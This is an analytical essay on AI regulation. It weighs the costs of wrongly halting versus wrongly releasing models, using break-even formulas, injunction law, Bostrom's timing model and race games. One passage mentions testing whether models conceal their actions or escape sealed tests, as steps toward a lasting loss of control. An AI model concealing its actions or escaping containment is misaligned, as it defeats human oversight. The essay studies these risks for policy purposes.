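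Limiting the size of the loss keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the sum. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the figure American agencies use, extinction costs $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then has an expected cost of $80,000, which is less than the cost of a hearing. If an analyst also counts a thousand trillion future people at the same value, the expected cost rises to about $10 billion, and the tiny probability matters again. The extravagant conclusions come mostly from such additions, and the case for caution about AI doesn't depend on them.

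Jones calculates how much the United States should spend to reduce a one-off risk of extinction, leaving future generations out of the calculation. If the risk is 1 per cent and money could remove half of it, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income a year for ten years. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the best policy is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety. Across ten million simulations with risks between zero and 2 per cent, the best spending averages 8.1 per cent of income, but it is zero in a third of them. The spending figures depend on a guess about how much the money would reduce the risk.

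If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, the threshold for intervening falls to zero and no evidence could change the decision. But infinite stakes can appear on both sides. Jones's 2023 paper includes a calculation with a coefficient of 2 and AI that brings unlimited consumption. Giving the distant future almost full weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7 to 3 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. An enormous future can therefore support extreme caution or extreme haste, depending on how much AI reduces mortality. Comparing the two errors requires assigning a finite value to the harm from each, even if the values are very large and disputed.

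Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution was that it forbids inaction as well as action, because both carry risks. Bostrom (2026) applies this point to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

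These figures leave out people not yet born, and they compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom's model allows for delay, waiting is often best, usually for less than ten years, if the risk starts high and safety research makes steady progress. An early launch is generally better if the initial risk is low or research achieves little. A precautionary rule that forbids everything is useless, but an authority can still compare the dangers of a two-year delay with those of an immediate release. That comparison has to include the harm done by halting, which may sometimes be catastrophic too.

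A limited argument for precaution survives the objections. An authority should delay a release if the possible harm is irreversible, the delay will probably reveal or reduce the danger, and the probability of harm exceeds the threshold set by the cost of the delay and a finite estimate of the harm. A permanent ban is justified only at much higher probabilities. In the first example, at a 10 per cent chance of harm, a delay is worth 7.2 and a ban is worth nothing.

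### How much evidence a delay needs

The authority only needs to know whether the probability of harm is above the threshold. If informed people put it anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent and the threshold is 4 per cent, they can all support a delay. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 30 per cent, the argument is incomplete until somebody narrows the range.

Larger losses lower the threshold but make it harder to show whether a model's probability of harm is above or below it. The last column gives the number of independent trials, all without harm, needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below the threshold.

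| Loss if harmful | Cost of wrongly delaying | Threshold for a delay | Harmless trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3.8% | About 80 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | About 750 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | About 7,500 |

Nobody can run 7,500 trials of a possible catastrophe, and a short record without accidents proves little. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the same calculation, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent. They also point out that developers choose which failures to publish and that researchers study what is easy to measure, so a regulator who demands conclusive evidence will neglect some dangers. But missing evidence doesn't show that a danger is likely, so it is a better argument for making developers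 test their systems and report the results than for assuming the worst.

The authority can better estimate the probability of a catastrophe by dividing it into steps and studying each one. An attack on the water utility succeeds only if the model produces a workable plan, someone tries to carry it out, and the utility's defences fail. If the chance of a workable plan is 30 per cent, the chance that someone then attempts it is 50 per cent, and the chance that the defences then fail is 25 per cent, the chance of a successful attack is 3.75 per cent, just under the threshold of 3.8 per cent. If engineers test the defences and revise the 25 per cent estimate to 30 per cent, the chance of a successful attack rises to 4.5 per cent, and the authority should delay the release.

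Some of the steps that would lead to a lasting loss of control can be studied. Testers can check whether a model conceals what it does, or whether it can get out of a sealed test. But they can't observe whether a much more capable successor would do the same and succeed, so the estimate for that step still rests on expert judgment. If the surveyed researchers' judgment is roughly right, their 5 or 10 per cent would be enough to justify a delay in the first row of the table, but nobody has yet been able to test that judgment.

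## What does a wrongful halt of AI cost, and can it be undone?

The 3.8 per cent threshold for delaying a model assumed that a wrongful delay costs 2 units and a wrongful release 50. Supporters of caution often assume a similar ratio, because a company can release a halted model next month but nobody can undo a catastrophe. That belief needs checking as carefully as Easterbrook's belief that markets repair the harm courts miss, because a halt may cost more than it seems to and may last longer than anyone intended.

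### What society loses

When an authority halts a model, the developer loses revenue at once, but society may lose less or more than the developer does. If a customer moves to a competitor's model that is nearly as good, the competitor earns most of the lost revenue, and society loses only the difference in quality and the trouble of switching. But people often value a service at more than its price, and those who find no substitute lose all of that value.

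Computers also lose value while they sit idle. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that one very large data centre could cost $100 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, that comes to about $55 million a day. An order against a single model would leave the machines free for other work, but an order to stop all training might not.

Withdrawing a model that people already use does more harm than delaying a new one, because they have built it into their work. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. A block of that length would disrupt a hospital that relied on a model to sort its scans much more than a student, who could wait or find a way around it.

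A halt can also delay discoveries. The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years and many people in poor countries died as a result. Broughel works for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for less regulation.

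A wrongful halt may also scare off investors in other AI companies. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, according to Abiri. If one wrongful halt drove away 1 per cent of a year's investment, about $1.1 billion would go elsewhere. Society would lose only the extra return that the money would have earned in AI, but a series of unpredictable halts could drive away much more investment.

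Few real figures exist for the total cost of a halt, because governments have rarely stopped a large AI developer. Abiri reports two figures that give some idea of the scale. New American export controls in 2025 cost the chip maker Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, or $88 million a day. In China, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while officials completed a security assessment.

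### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of a halt, H the harm that the model would do if it is dangerous, and e the share of that harm that the halt would avert. The authority incurs C whether or not the model is dangerous, so the halt pays when p × e × H > C, which means

p > C / (eH)

This is the earlier threshold formula in another form. A false positive costs C, the cost of the halt, and a false negative costs eH − C, the harm a halt would have averted minus the cost of the halt.

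Suppose a halt lasts 30 days and costs $50 million a day, or $1.5 billion in all. If it is meant to prevent a harm of $1 trillion, the halt breaks even when the chance of that harm is 0.15 per cent if it averts the whole harm, and 1.5 per cent if it averts a tenth. These inputs are illustrative, and no data here support the $1 trillion. Judging by the figures for Nvidia and the data centre, $50 million a day is a reasonable order of magnitude for stopping one large developer, although those figures measure sales and equipment, not the loss to society.

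| Harm if the model is dangerous | Halt averts all of it | Halt averts a tenth | Halt averts a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| $100 billion | 1.5% | 15% | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 15% | Never pays | Never pays |

A halt is therefore cheap only compared with a very large harm. If an attack on one water utility would do $10 billion of damage, and the chance of a successful attack is the 3.75 per cent estimated earlier, the expected harm is $375 million. Halting the whole model for 30 days would cost four times that. A cheaper measure, such as blocking requests about industrial control systems, might still be worthwhile. The halt might be worthwhile too if the same plan would work against many utilities.

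The share averted, e, is easy to overestimate. If nobody uses the 30 days to find or repair the fault, the harm arrives a month later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, postponing a $1 trillion loss by a month is worth about $4 billion, so the halt breaks even only if the probability of the loss is about 37 per cent.

Broughel's *Important question*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, converts the costs of regulation into deaths. People with less money spend less on protecting their health, and the article estimates that this causes about one death for every $75 million of lost income. At that rate, a halt costing $1.5 billion would cause about 20 deaths. But a $1 trillion disaster would cause about 13,000 deaths through lost income, on top of anyone it killed directly. Converting both losses into deaths at the same rate does not change the break-even probability.

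The article also argues that the death toll from a rule's cost grows over time. In its example, a rule saves 50 lives and costs $1 billion, three-quarters of which firms would otherwise have invested at 7 per cent a year. The article claims that after about ten years the rule has killed as many people as it saved. It would take about 32 years if, as the article assumes, the lost investment compounds at 7 per cent and the income loss that causes one death rises by 2 per cent a year.

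### Do halts end when they should?

Easterbrook feared wrongful bans mainly because precedents last. A halt order with an end date should avoid this problem, but Broughel writes that government policies "tend to be irreversible once embarked upon", and some historical evidence supports him.

The American rule that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60 took effect in 1960 and lasted until 2007, when Congress raised the age to 65. A rule may outlast even a set expiry date. A section of the Patriot Act that let American agencies demand business records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

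Nuclear power is the usual example of lasting over-regulation. The American regulator stopped licensing reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and started again the next year, so the formal pause was short. The tougher rules that followed lasted longer, and the regulator approved no new reactor for construction until 2012. Regulation was only part of the reason. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive.

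Japan's nuclear shutdown is closer to a temporary halt that never fully ended. The country had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Over the next year or so, they closed one by one for inspections, and officials would not let them reopen. By the end of 2025, only 14 had restarted, and owners had scrapped many of the others.

Other halts did end. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which the government later relaxed. In October 2014 the United States stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. ChatGPT was available again in Italy after four weeks.

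Regulators can also correct themselves gradually. Abiri notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, after Congress introduced fees and deadlines. AI rules have so far been easy to reverse in the United States. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

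These cases are too few to show how often a halt outlasts its reasons, but they suggest that much depends on whether someone has to act to end a measure or to keep it. Japan's reactors stayed shut unless officials approved each restart, whereas the Patriot Act provision needed a vote of Congress for each renewal and eventually failed to get one.

The table shows how renewal changes the example. Each time the 30-day order expires, the authority renews it with a fixed probability, and the extra months prevent no further harm.

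| Chance of renewal each time | Expected length | Expected cost | Break-even if the halt averts all of a $1 trillion harm | Break-even if it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | $1.5 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 60 days | $3 billion | 0.3% | 3% |
| 90% | 300 days | $15 billion | 1.5% | 15% |
| 99% | About 8 years | $150 billion | 15% | Never pays |

An order that officials renew almost automatically costs a hundred times as much as the one they announced. The last row probably overstates the cost of halting a single model, since newer models would soon have replaced it anyway. It is more realistic for a ban on a whole category.

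The larger worry is that one halt changes the rules for everything that comes later. Broughel uses a distinction drawn by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets. Some technologies are "born free" because they emerge in fields where nobody needs permission, while others are "born captive" in fields the state already regulates. A halt could move general-purpose AI from the first group to the second. Broughel warns that rules then accumulate, because governments add new ones without repealing the old.

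But both nuclear shutdowns followed accidents. If regulators had prevented the accidents, the public would have had less reason to demand the restrictions. An AI disaster could likewise lead to a much longer and clumsier halt than any authority would order beforehand, so a short halt that prevents a disaster may also prevent years of over-regulation. The danger of lasting bans is therefore a reason to avoid a reckless release as well as a reason to avoid a halt.

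### If delay costs lives

The $50 million a day leaves out what could be AI's most important benefit, preventing deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If AI is going to prevent nearly all of the 170,000 deaths a day mentioned earlier, and a 30-day halt delays this by the full 30 days, about 5 million more people will die.

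At $10 million a life, that loss is worth $51 trillion, so a halt that caused it would cost more than a $1 trillion harm, even if it were certain to prevent that harm. Against the extinction of 8 billion people, the halt would break even at an extinction probability of about 0.06 per cent if it averted the whole risk, and 0.6 per cent if it averted a tenth. Delay on this scale therefore reverses the asymmetry for an ordinary disaster, but not for a credible risk of extinction.

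Most halts would delay cures by less than the length of the halt, because other developers would carry on. Bostrom also points out that new treatments would still have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But if a halt put off the end of most deaths by even one hour, about 7,000 more people would die. Adding $71 billion for those lives raises the break-even probability in the $1 trillion example from 0.15 to 7.2 per cent.

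Nobody can say whether halting one model would delay new treatments by an hour, a month or not at all. A speculative cure for death can distort an error-cost estimate in the same way as a speculative doomsday, so anyone who invokes either should have to give specifics. For the cure, that means explaining which treatments the model would bring forward, by how long, and why no other model could do the work. Somebody might be able to explain this for a system that is already designing drugs, but the expected delay from halting a general chatbot is probably close to zero.

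In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, though Bostrom has said in a comment that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. Haggstrom also argues that most people would never accept a large risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance of living to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds, to Binder's surprise, that a rational gamble for humanity could include risks of a few per cent, which is far below Bostrom's 97 per cent.

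Bostrom's model often favours some delay, but the benefit depends on when the delay happens. In one version, safety improves fastest just after a developer has built a very capable system, because researchers can then study the system itself. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and then slows. The best plan is often to pause once the system is built, for a few months or a few years, before releasing it widely. An earlier halt improves safety less per month, and if people decide that it was pointless, they may refuse to halt again when it would do more good.

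### If the less careful developer gains

So far a halt has either averted the harm or failed to. It could also make the harm more likely, by handing the lead to a developer that takes less care. Call the resulting increase in the chance of the same disaster δ. The halt now pays only if

p × e > C/H + δ

With the $1.5 billion halt and the $1 trillion harm, C/H is 0.15 per cent. If δ is one percentage point, the halt has to cut the original risk by at least 1.15 points. Making the disaster ten times worse lowers C/H to 0.015 per cent but leaves δ at one point, so the halt must still cut the original risk by more than one point. The size of the possible catastrophe, which is the main argument for cheap halts, therefore does not answer this objection.

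Many people in government and industry believe that δ is large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument against a pause to the US Senate in 2023, and OpenAI and Google have cited competition with other countries when asking for lighter rules. These companies would profit from lighter rules. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University with no such obvious stake, argued in 2010 that governments should support research on friendly AI and regulate it lightly.

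Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, replies that the race argument holds only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers down significantly, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Of these three conditions, the first has the strongest evidence against it. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But in late 2026 the best Chinese models with published weights were still some months behind the leading American models.

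This evidence supports both sides. If rivals catch up within months, the lead lost in a 30-day halt is worth little. But fast imitation also reduces e, because a halt that applies only to American developers averts less harm if a Chinese developer will soon have the same dangerous capability.

Abiri's argument that regulation need not slow developers is weaker when applied to halts. It draws on environmental standards, drug reviews and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms keep working under clear rules, while a halt is meant to stop work. Abiri does show that China also regulates AI. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu's six-month wait was far longer than the halt in the example.

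Abiri argues that careless developers give their own country's enemies better tools for hacking, propaganda and biological weapons. Whether a halt in one country reduces those dangers depends on how its rivals respond. Roussel and colleagues model this as a game in which two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version shows how the choice can change. Suppose two evenly matched states value winning at 1 and losing at 0, and a state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. Each state that races adds a separate 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that does X harm to each state.

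- If the other state pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15X and pausing is worth 0.5. Pausing is better once X exceeds about 2.3.
- If the other state races, racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28X and pausing is worth −0.15X. Pausing is better once X exceeds about 2.8.

Both states race below 2.3, and above 2.8 each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. The race argument assumes that governments are below 2.3, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a mutual pause at present. They also find that a state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence.

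Less careful rivals can include non-state actors. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel worries that pauses would restrain well-meaning firms and leave the field to terrorists and hackers. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, adds that defenders need powerful AI too. A model that might help someone attack a water utility could also help the utility find its weak points first. Stout, who works at the International Center for Law & Economics, which Geoffrey Manne founded, is criticising a plan for licensed inspectors of AI systems rather than a halt. The point about defence also applies to a halt, but it supports giving utilities access to the model before the public more than it supports a general release.

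### Who controls AI during a halt?

A halt could also give a few people dangerous amounts of power. Bostrom suggests that a government might exempt its armed forces, so that work on AI continued in secret with less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. Leaders could then use the technology to seize or keep power. He also suggests that an international ban would need inspectors and close monitoring of computers, and that this system of control might grow into tyranny. Broughel likewise describes global totalitarian rule as an existential threat in its own right.

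Bostrom offers these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. Some apply only to long or worldwide halts. Keeping one company's new model off the market for 30 days, for example, does not require a global police force. A national ban with a military exemption is much more dangerous, because it can last for years while the exempt group continues to improve its AI.

A worldwide ban might also be the hardest to end. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge could postpone release each time the date arrives. Competition normally prevents endless delay, but a worldwide ban removes it. The same ban would do the most to stop a careless developer from taking the lead, so there is a direct trade-off between keeping δ low and making sure the halt can end.

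The argument that a halt does little damage is strongest when one developer is clearly ahead, the order covers one model for a fixed time, and researchers have a specific fault to repair. A 30-day delay then gives up little of the lead, and if a rival caught up, the authority would face pressure to end the halt. If a careless rival already had an equally capable model, the authority should order the halt only if it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the rival's gain would increase it. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and a halt would avert half of that risk, a one-percentage-point increase in the risk from the rival would cancel the benefit and make the halt a mistake.

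## How can the law make both errors cheaper?

The harm from a mistaken halt or release depends partly on legal rules, such as those that set how long an order lasts, how soon the developer can challenge it, and who pays if the authority was wrong. American courts have long experience with such rules, because judges often have to issue orders before they know which side is right.

### Orders given before the trial

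A lawsuit can last for years, and one side may go bankrupt in the meantime. A judge can therefore issue a preliminary injunction, which tells someone to do something, or to stop doing it, until the trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, by then a federal appeal judge, wrote that the judge should minimise the expected cost of a mistake, and should grant the injunction only if

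P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Lawyers call this the Leubsdorf–Posner formula, because Posner drew on a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf. Solving for P gives

P > Hd / (Hp + Hd)

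which is the threshold formula again. A wrongly granted injunction is a false positive, and a wrongly refused one is a false negative.

American Hospital Supply, the world's largest distributor of medical supplies, had an exclusive contract to sell surgical staplers from a small firm called Hospital Products. In June 1985 Hospital Products told dealers that the contract was over. The distributor sued, and a trial judge ordered Hospital Products to keep to the contract until the trial. Posner's court upheld the order two to one.

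Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment can't make good. The distributor was holding unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. A court could have awarded damages for any loss on them, but Hospital Products was insolvent, so the distributor would probably have collected little. Posner gave much less weight to the difficulty of measuring the loss, because a court that has to guess at damages is as likely to award too much as too little.

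The table uses invented figures. A wrongly refused order costs the distributor $10 million, and a wrongly granted one costs the manufacturer $6 million.

| | Irreparable harm to the distributor | Irreparable harm to the manufacturer | Probability needed for an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can recover anything later | $10 million | $6 million | 37.5% |
| The manufacturer can pay $9 million in damages | $1 million | $6 million | 86% |
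| The manufacturer is insolvent, and the distributor has posted a $5 million bond | $10 million | $1 million | 9% |

A bond is money the plaintiff puts up in case the order turns out to be a mistake. American Hospital Supply had posted $5 million.

Much of the harm from an AI model could be irreparable in this sense, because a disaster could cost far more than the developer owns, and money can't reverse deaths.

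Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, thought the majority had imagined losses for the distributor that the evidence didn't support, and had given too little weight to the danger to the manufacturer, Hospital Products. The company was one of only two makers of such staplers outside the communist world, and a bond could not replace its business, which the injunction might help to destroy. A start-up with a single AI model could make the same objection to a halt order.

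### Acting first and holding the hearing later

In 1972 officials decided from written reports that George Eldridge could work again, and stopped his disability benefits. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and told judges to consider three things in such cases:

- how much the person stands to lose
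- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and in delay to its work

This is close to the calculation that Posner proposed three years earlier for hearings about licences. Eldridge could recover most of his loss, because anyone who won a later hearing received full back payments. In 1970 the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited for a later one.

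The probability of a mistake was hard to establish in Eldridge's case too. The two sides' figures for how often officials reversed such decisions ranged from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those that claimants kept appealing.

An AI developer would have a good argument for a hearing before regulators halt its work, because lost time can't be recovered. But American courts allow officials to act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago officials to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry they believed to be rotten, as long as the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a mining law that is a closer model for AI. That law requires an inspector who finds an immediate danger to the public to stop the work at once. The mine's operator can ask for temporary relief, and officials must answer within five days. The order to stop expires after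 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing near the mine.

An example shows why it matters whether a hearing comes before or after a halt. Suppose a model already on sale has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and a harmful model has a 1 per cent chance each day of causing a $100 billion disaster. A halt lasts 30 days and costs $50 million a day. A hearing takes ten days to arrange before a halt or five days to arrange after one, and would catch half of all mistaken halts.

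- If the authority holds the hearing first, it saves about $675 million in mistaken halts, but the model stays on sale for ten more days, at an expected cost of about $960 million.
- If it halts the model first, the hearing still saves about $560 million, and the public avoids those ten days of risk.

Acting before the hearing gives up only about $115 million of the hearing's benefit. If the model is not yet on sale, the authority can hold the hearing before the release date.

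A quick review can also lift a justified halt by mistake. If reviewers did this to one justified halt in ten on the fifth day, the expected harm over the next 25 days would be about $220 million, which would use up two-fifths of the $560 million. The review should still be quick, but the reviewers need to see the same test results as the officials who ordered the halt.

### Orders that end by themselves

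American judges can act even faster with a temporary restraining order, which they may issue before the other side can respond. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, according to Florida Justice's *FRCP 65 Injunctions*. The other side can give two days' notice and ask the judge to cancel it, under the federal rules reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*.

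An automatic end date limits the harm from false positives, because a mistaken halt lapses unless officials renew it. But it can create false negatives. If the authority needs three weeks to test a repaired model and its order lasts only two, it has to either renew the order without new evidence or let an untested model go back on sale. The first order should therefore last about as long as the test takes, and the authority should have to show what it has learned before it gets an extension. The developer controls access to the model and could delay the tests until the order expired, so the clock should stop while the developer withholds anything the testers need.

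A narrower order costs less but usually prevents less harm. The table compares a full halt with a filter that blocks requests about industrial control systems. Suppose the halt costs $1.5 billion and prevents 90 per cent of the expected harm, while the filter costs $15 million and prevents 60 per cent. Each figure in the table is the cost of the measure plus the expected harm that remains.

| | If the expected harm is $375 million | If the expected harm is $37.5 billion |
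|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $375 million | $37.5 billion |
| Filter | $165 million | $15 billion |
| Full halt | $1.54 billion | $5.25 billion |

The filter is best when the expected harm is modest, and the halt is best once it exceeds about $5 billion. The filter disrupts the work of honest engineers, who can no longer get answers about their own equipment, and some attackers get around it by asking in another way. It also works only if the authority knows which abilities are dangerous. The authority knew this for the three bad runs, but it may not know it for a model that behaves unpredictably.

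### Paying for mistaken halts

A private plaintiff who wants an injunction normally has to give security for the losses the injunction would cause if it proved wrongful. The US government doesn't have to, according to the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions*. A developer that lost a month's revenue to an injunction the government obtained by mistake would therefore have no bond to claim against.

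Compensating developers for mistaken halts would mainly improve their incentive to test. In an earlier example, frequent mistaken halts meant that a careless developer expected to lose $11 million and a careful one $7 million, so testing saved only $4 million and wasn't worth its $5 million cost. If the government refunded the careful developer's $7 million, testing would save $11 million and the developer would test again. The refund has to depend on thorough testing, because paying careless developers as well would weaken the incentive. Compensation wouldn't reduce what society loses while a good model is off the market, and users who had to manage without it would probably get nothing.

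Making an authority pay for its mistakes could lead to more false negatives. If it had to find $1.5 billion in its own budget after a mistake, it might not dare to halt a dangerous model. Paying from general taxation would reduce that fear, but would also give officials less reason to avoid mistakes.

Someone would also have to decide which halts were mistaken. In *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014), the Second Circuit held that a judge must find the restraint wrongful before paying anyone from the security. A trial can settle whether a company broke a contract, but if a developer repairs its model during a halt, nobody may ever learn whether the original would have done harm. The government could avoid the question by paying a fixed sum for every day of a halt after the first 30, but some of that money would go to developers whose models were dangerous.

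### Testing on a limited number of users

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does, and who can't observe the developer's beliefs. Economists' usual remedy, making the developer pay for harm to others, fails here because a developer who expects no harm also expects to pay nothing. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, but the right tax would depend on the developer's beliefs, and developers could pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

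Guerreiro and colleagues show that limiting the number of users works better than taxing each user. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, it permits a trial with a limited number of users, then either approves the model for everyone or makes the developer withdraw it. The developer's beliefs no longer matter, because it will sell as many licences as the regulator allows.

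The size of the trial depends on a ratio that they call Λ. It compares the expected gain per future user from what the trial could teach with the expected net harm per trial user now. The best number of trial users is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the number of potential users, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α, which is below 1, sets how quickly the chance of learning rises as the trial grows. Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 1 million and α is one half.

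| Λ | Best size of trial | Chance of learning something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62,500 users | 25% |
| 1% | 250,000 users | 50% |
| 2% | 1 million users | 100% |

Even a small gain for each future user can justify a large trial, because there are so many future users. A trial reduces the harm from both errors. A harmful model reaches fewer people before the regulator withdraws it, and the trial can produce evidence for a good model that the regulator would otherwise have banned. But trial users and the people around them bear some expected harm, and everyone else has to wait.

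Developers sometimes do this without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model, so that the company could learn about the risks before a wider release.

Their result holds only if the first release can be reversed. Otherwise the trial loses its purpose, and the regulator has to either permit the AI model or forbid it. A trial that gives users the model's weights, for example, can't be reversed. Their analysis also assumes that harm to others rises in proportion to the number of users, so it leaves out dangers such as a single trial user attacking a water utility.

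Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy still gives the regulator what it wants but may ban a good model. The trial can correct that mistake only if good results change the regulator's mind.

### Are some safeguards free?

Better information seems to offer an escape from the trade-off, because a more accurate test can make both errors rarer.

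In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. To prepare, governments would pay for independent tests, hire many more experts, improve security at AI companies, protect employees who disclose dangers, and require developers to report risks. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on this, because AI might transform the world within ten years and a competent agency takes years to build.

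They call such policies "win-win". Their best example is a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months with the results of safety tests. The rule would have cost the companies little, mainly because they were already running those tests.

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch also rejects the idea that effective regulation must trade safety against innovation. Herbosch favours procedural duties, such as recording how a model performed in tests and what the developer did to improve it. These duties constrain developers much less than rules about which models they may build. They also help victims prove their case and help regulators keep track of what AI can do. Herbosch says such measures impose "minimal cost relative to their regulatory impact".

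That claim describes a very good trade-off, but still a trade-off. Herbosch names it after the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a small share of the effort often produces most of the result. Documentation rules don't meet the stricter standard that economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, because compliance takes money away from research, as Herbosch accepts. Herbosch also examines only liability and discrimination law, where the main problem is that victims lack evidence. Good records help much less if the harm is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

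The value of information depends on the relative cost of the two errors, as the earlier example of a weak test shows. Suppose a wrongful halt costs $1.5 billion. When a missed harm cost the same, the test saved less than $150,000 per model, because its results hardly ever changed the decision. When a missed harm cost 19 times as much, the same test saved about $550 million per model. A duty to run and document the test, at $10 million per model, would cost far more than it saved in the first case and far less in the second.

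Some safeguards impose so little burden that people who disagree about the danger could still support them, but each must be assessed separately. Curl and Rozenshtein (*Mapping AI Policy*, 2026) expect "few free lunches" in AI policy and note that limiting a model's ability to attack may also make it less useful for good purposes.

Information prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. Winter and Bullock deliberately don't propose wider emergency powers, because governments could use them to punish opponents or entrench themselves. They cite the recent dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government was punishing a company over a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies. They admit that officials might need to do similar things quickly in a real emergency.

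This caution about emergency powers reduces the risk of wrongful halts, but an agency that discovered a dangerous model might then have to ask Congress for the power to stop it. Congress could be too slow. Winter and Bullock point out that it passed only 27 laws in 2023, though they use this to argue against a federal ban on state AI laws, because the ban would be hard to repeal. Another of their suggestions could help. Legislators can pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model helping testers to take control of a utility. Legislators would then decide calmly what justifies a halt, and officials would have less room to invent a reason.

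### What Europe and three American states can stop

The European Union has the strongest power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*). Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

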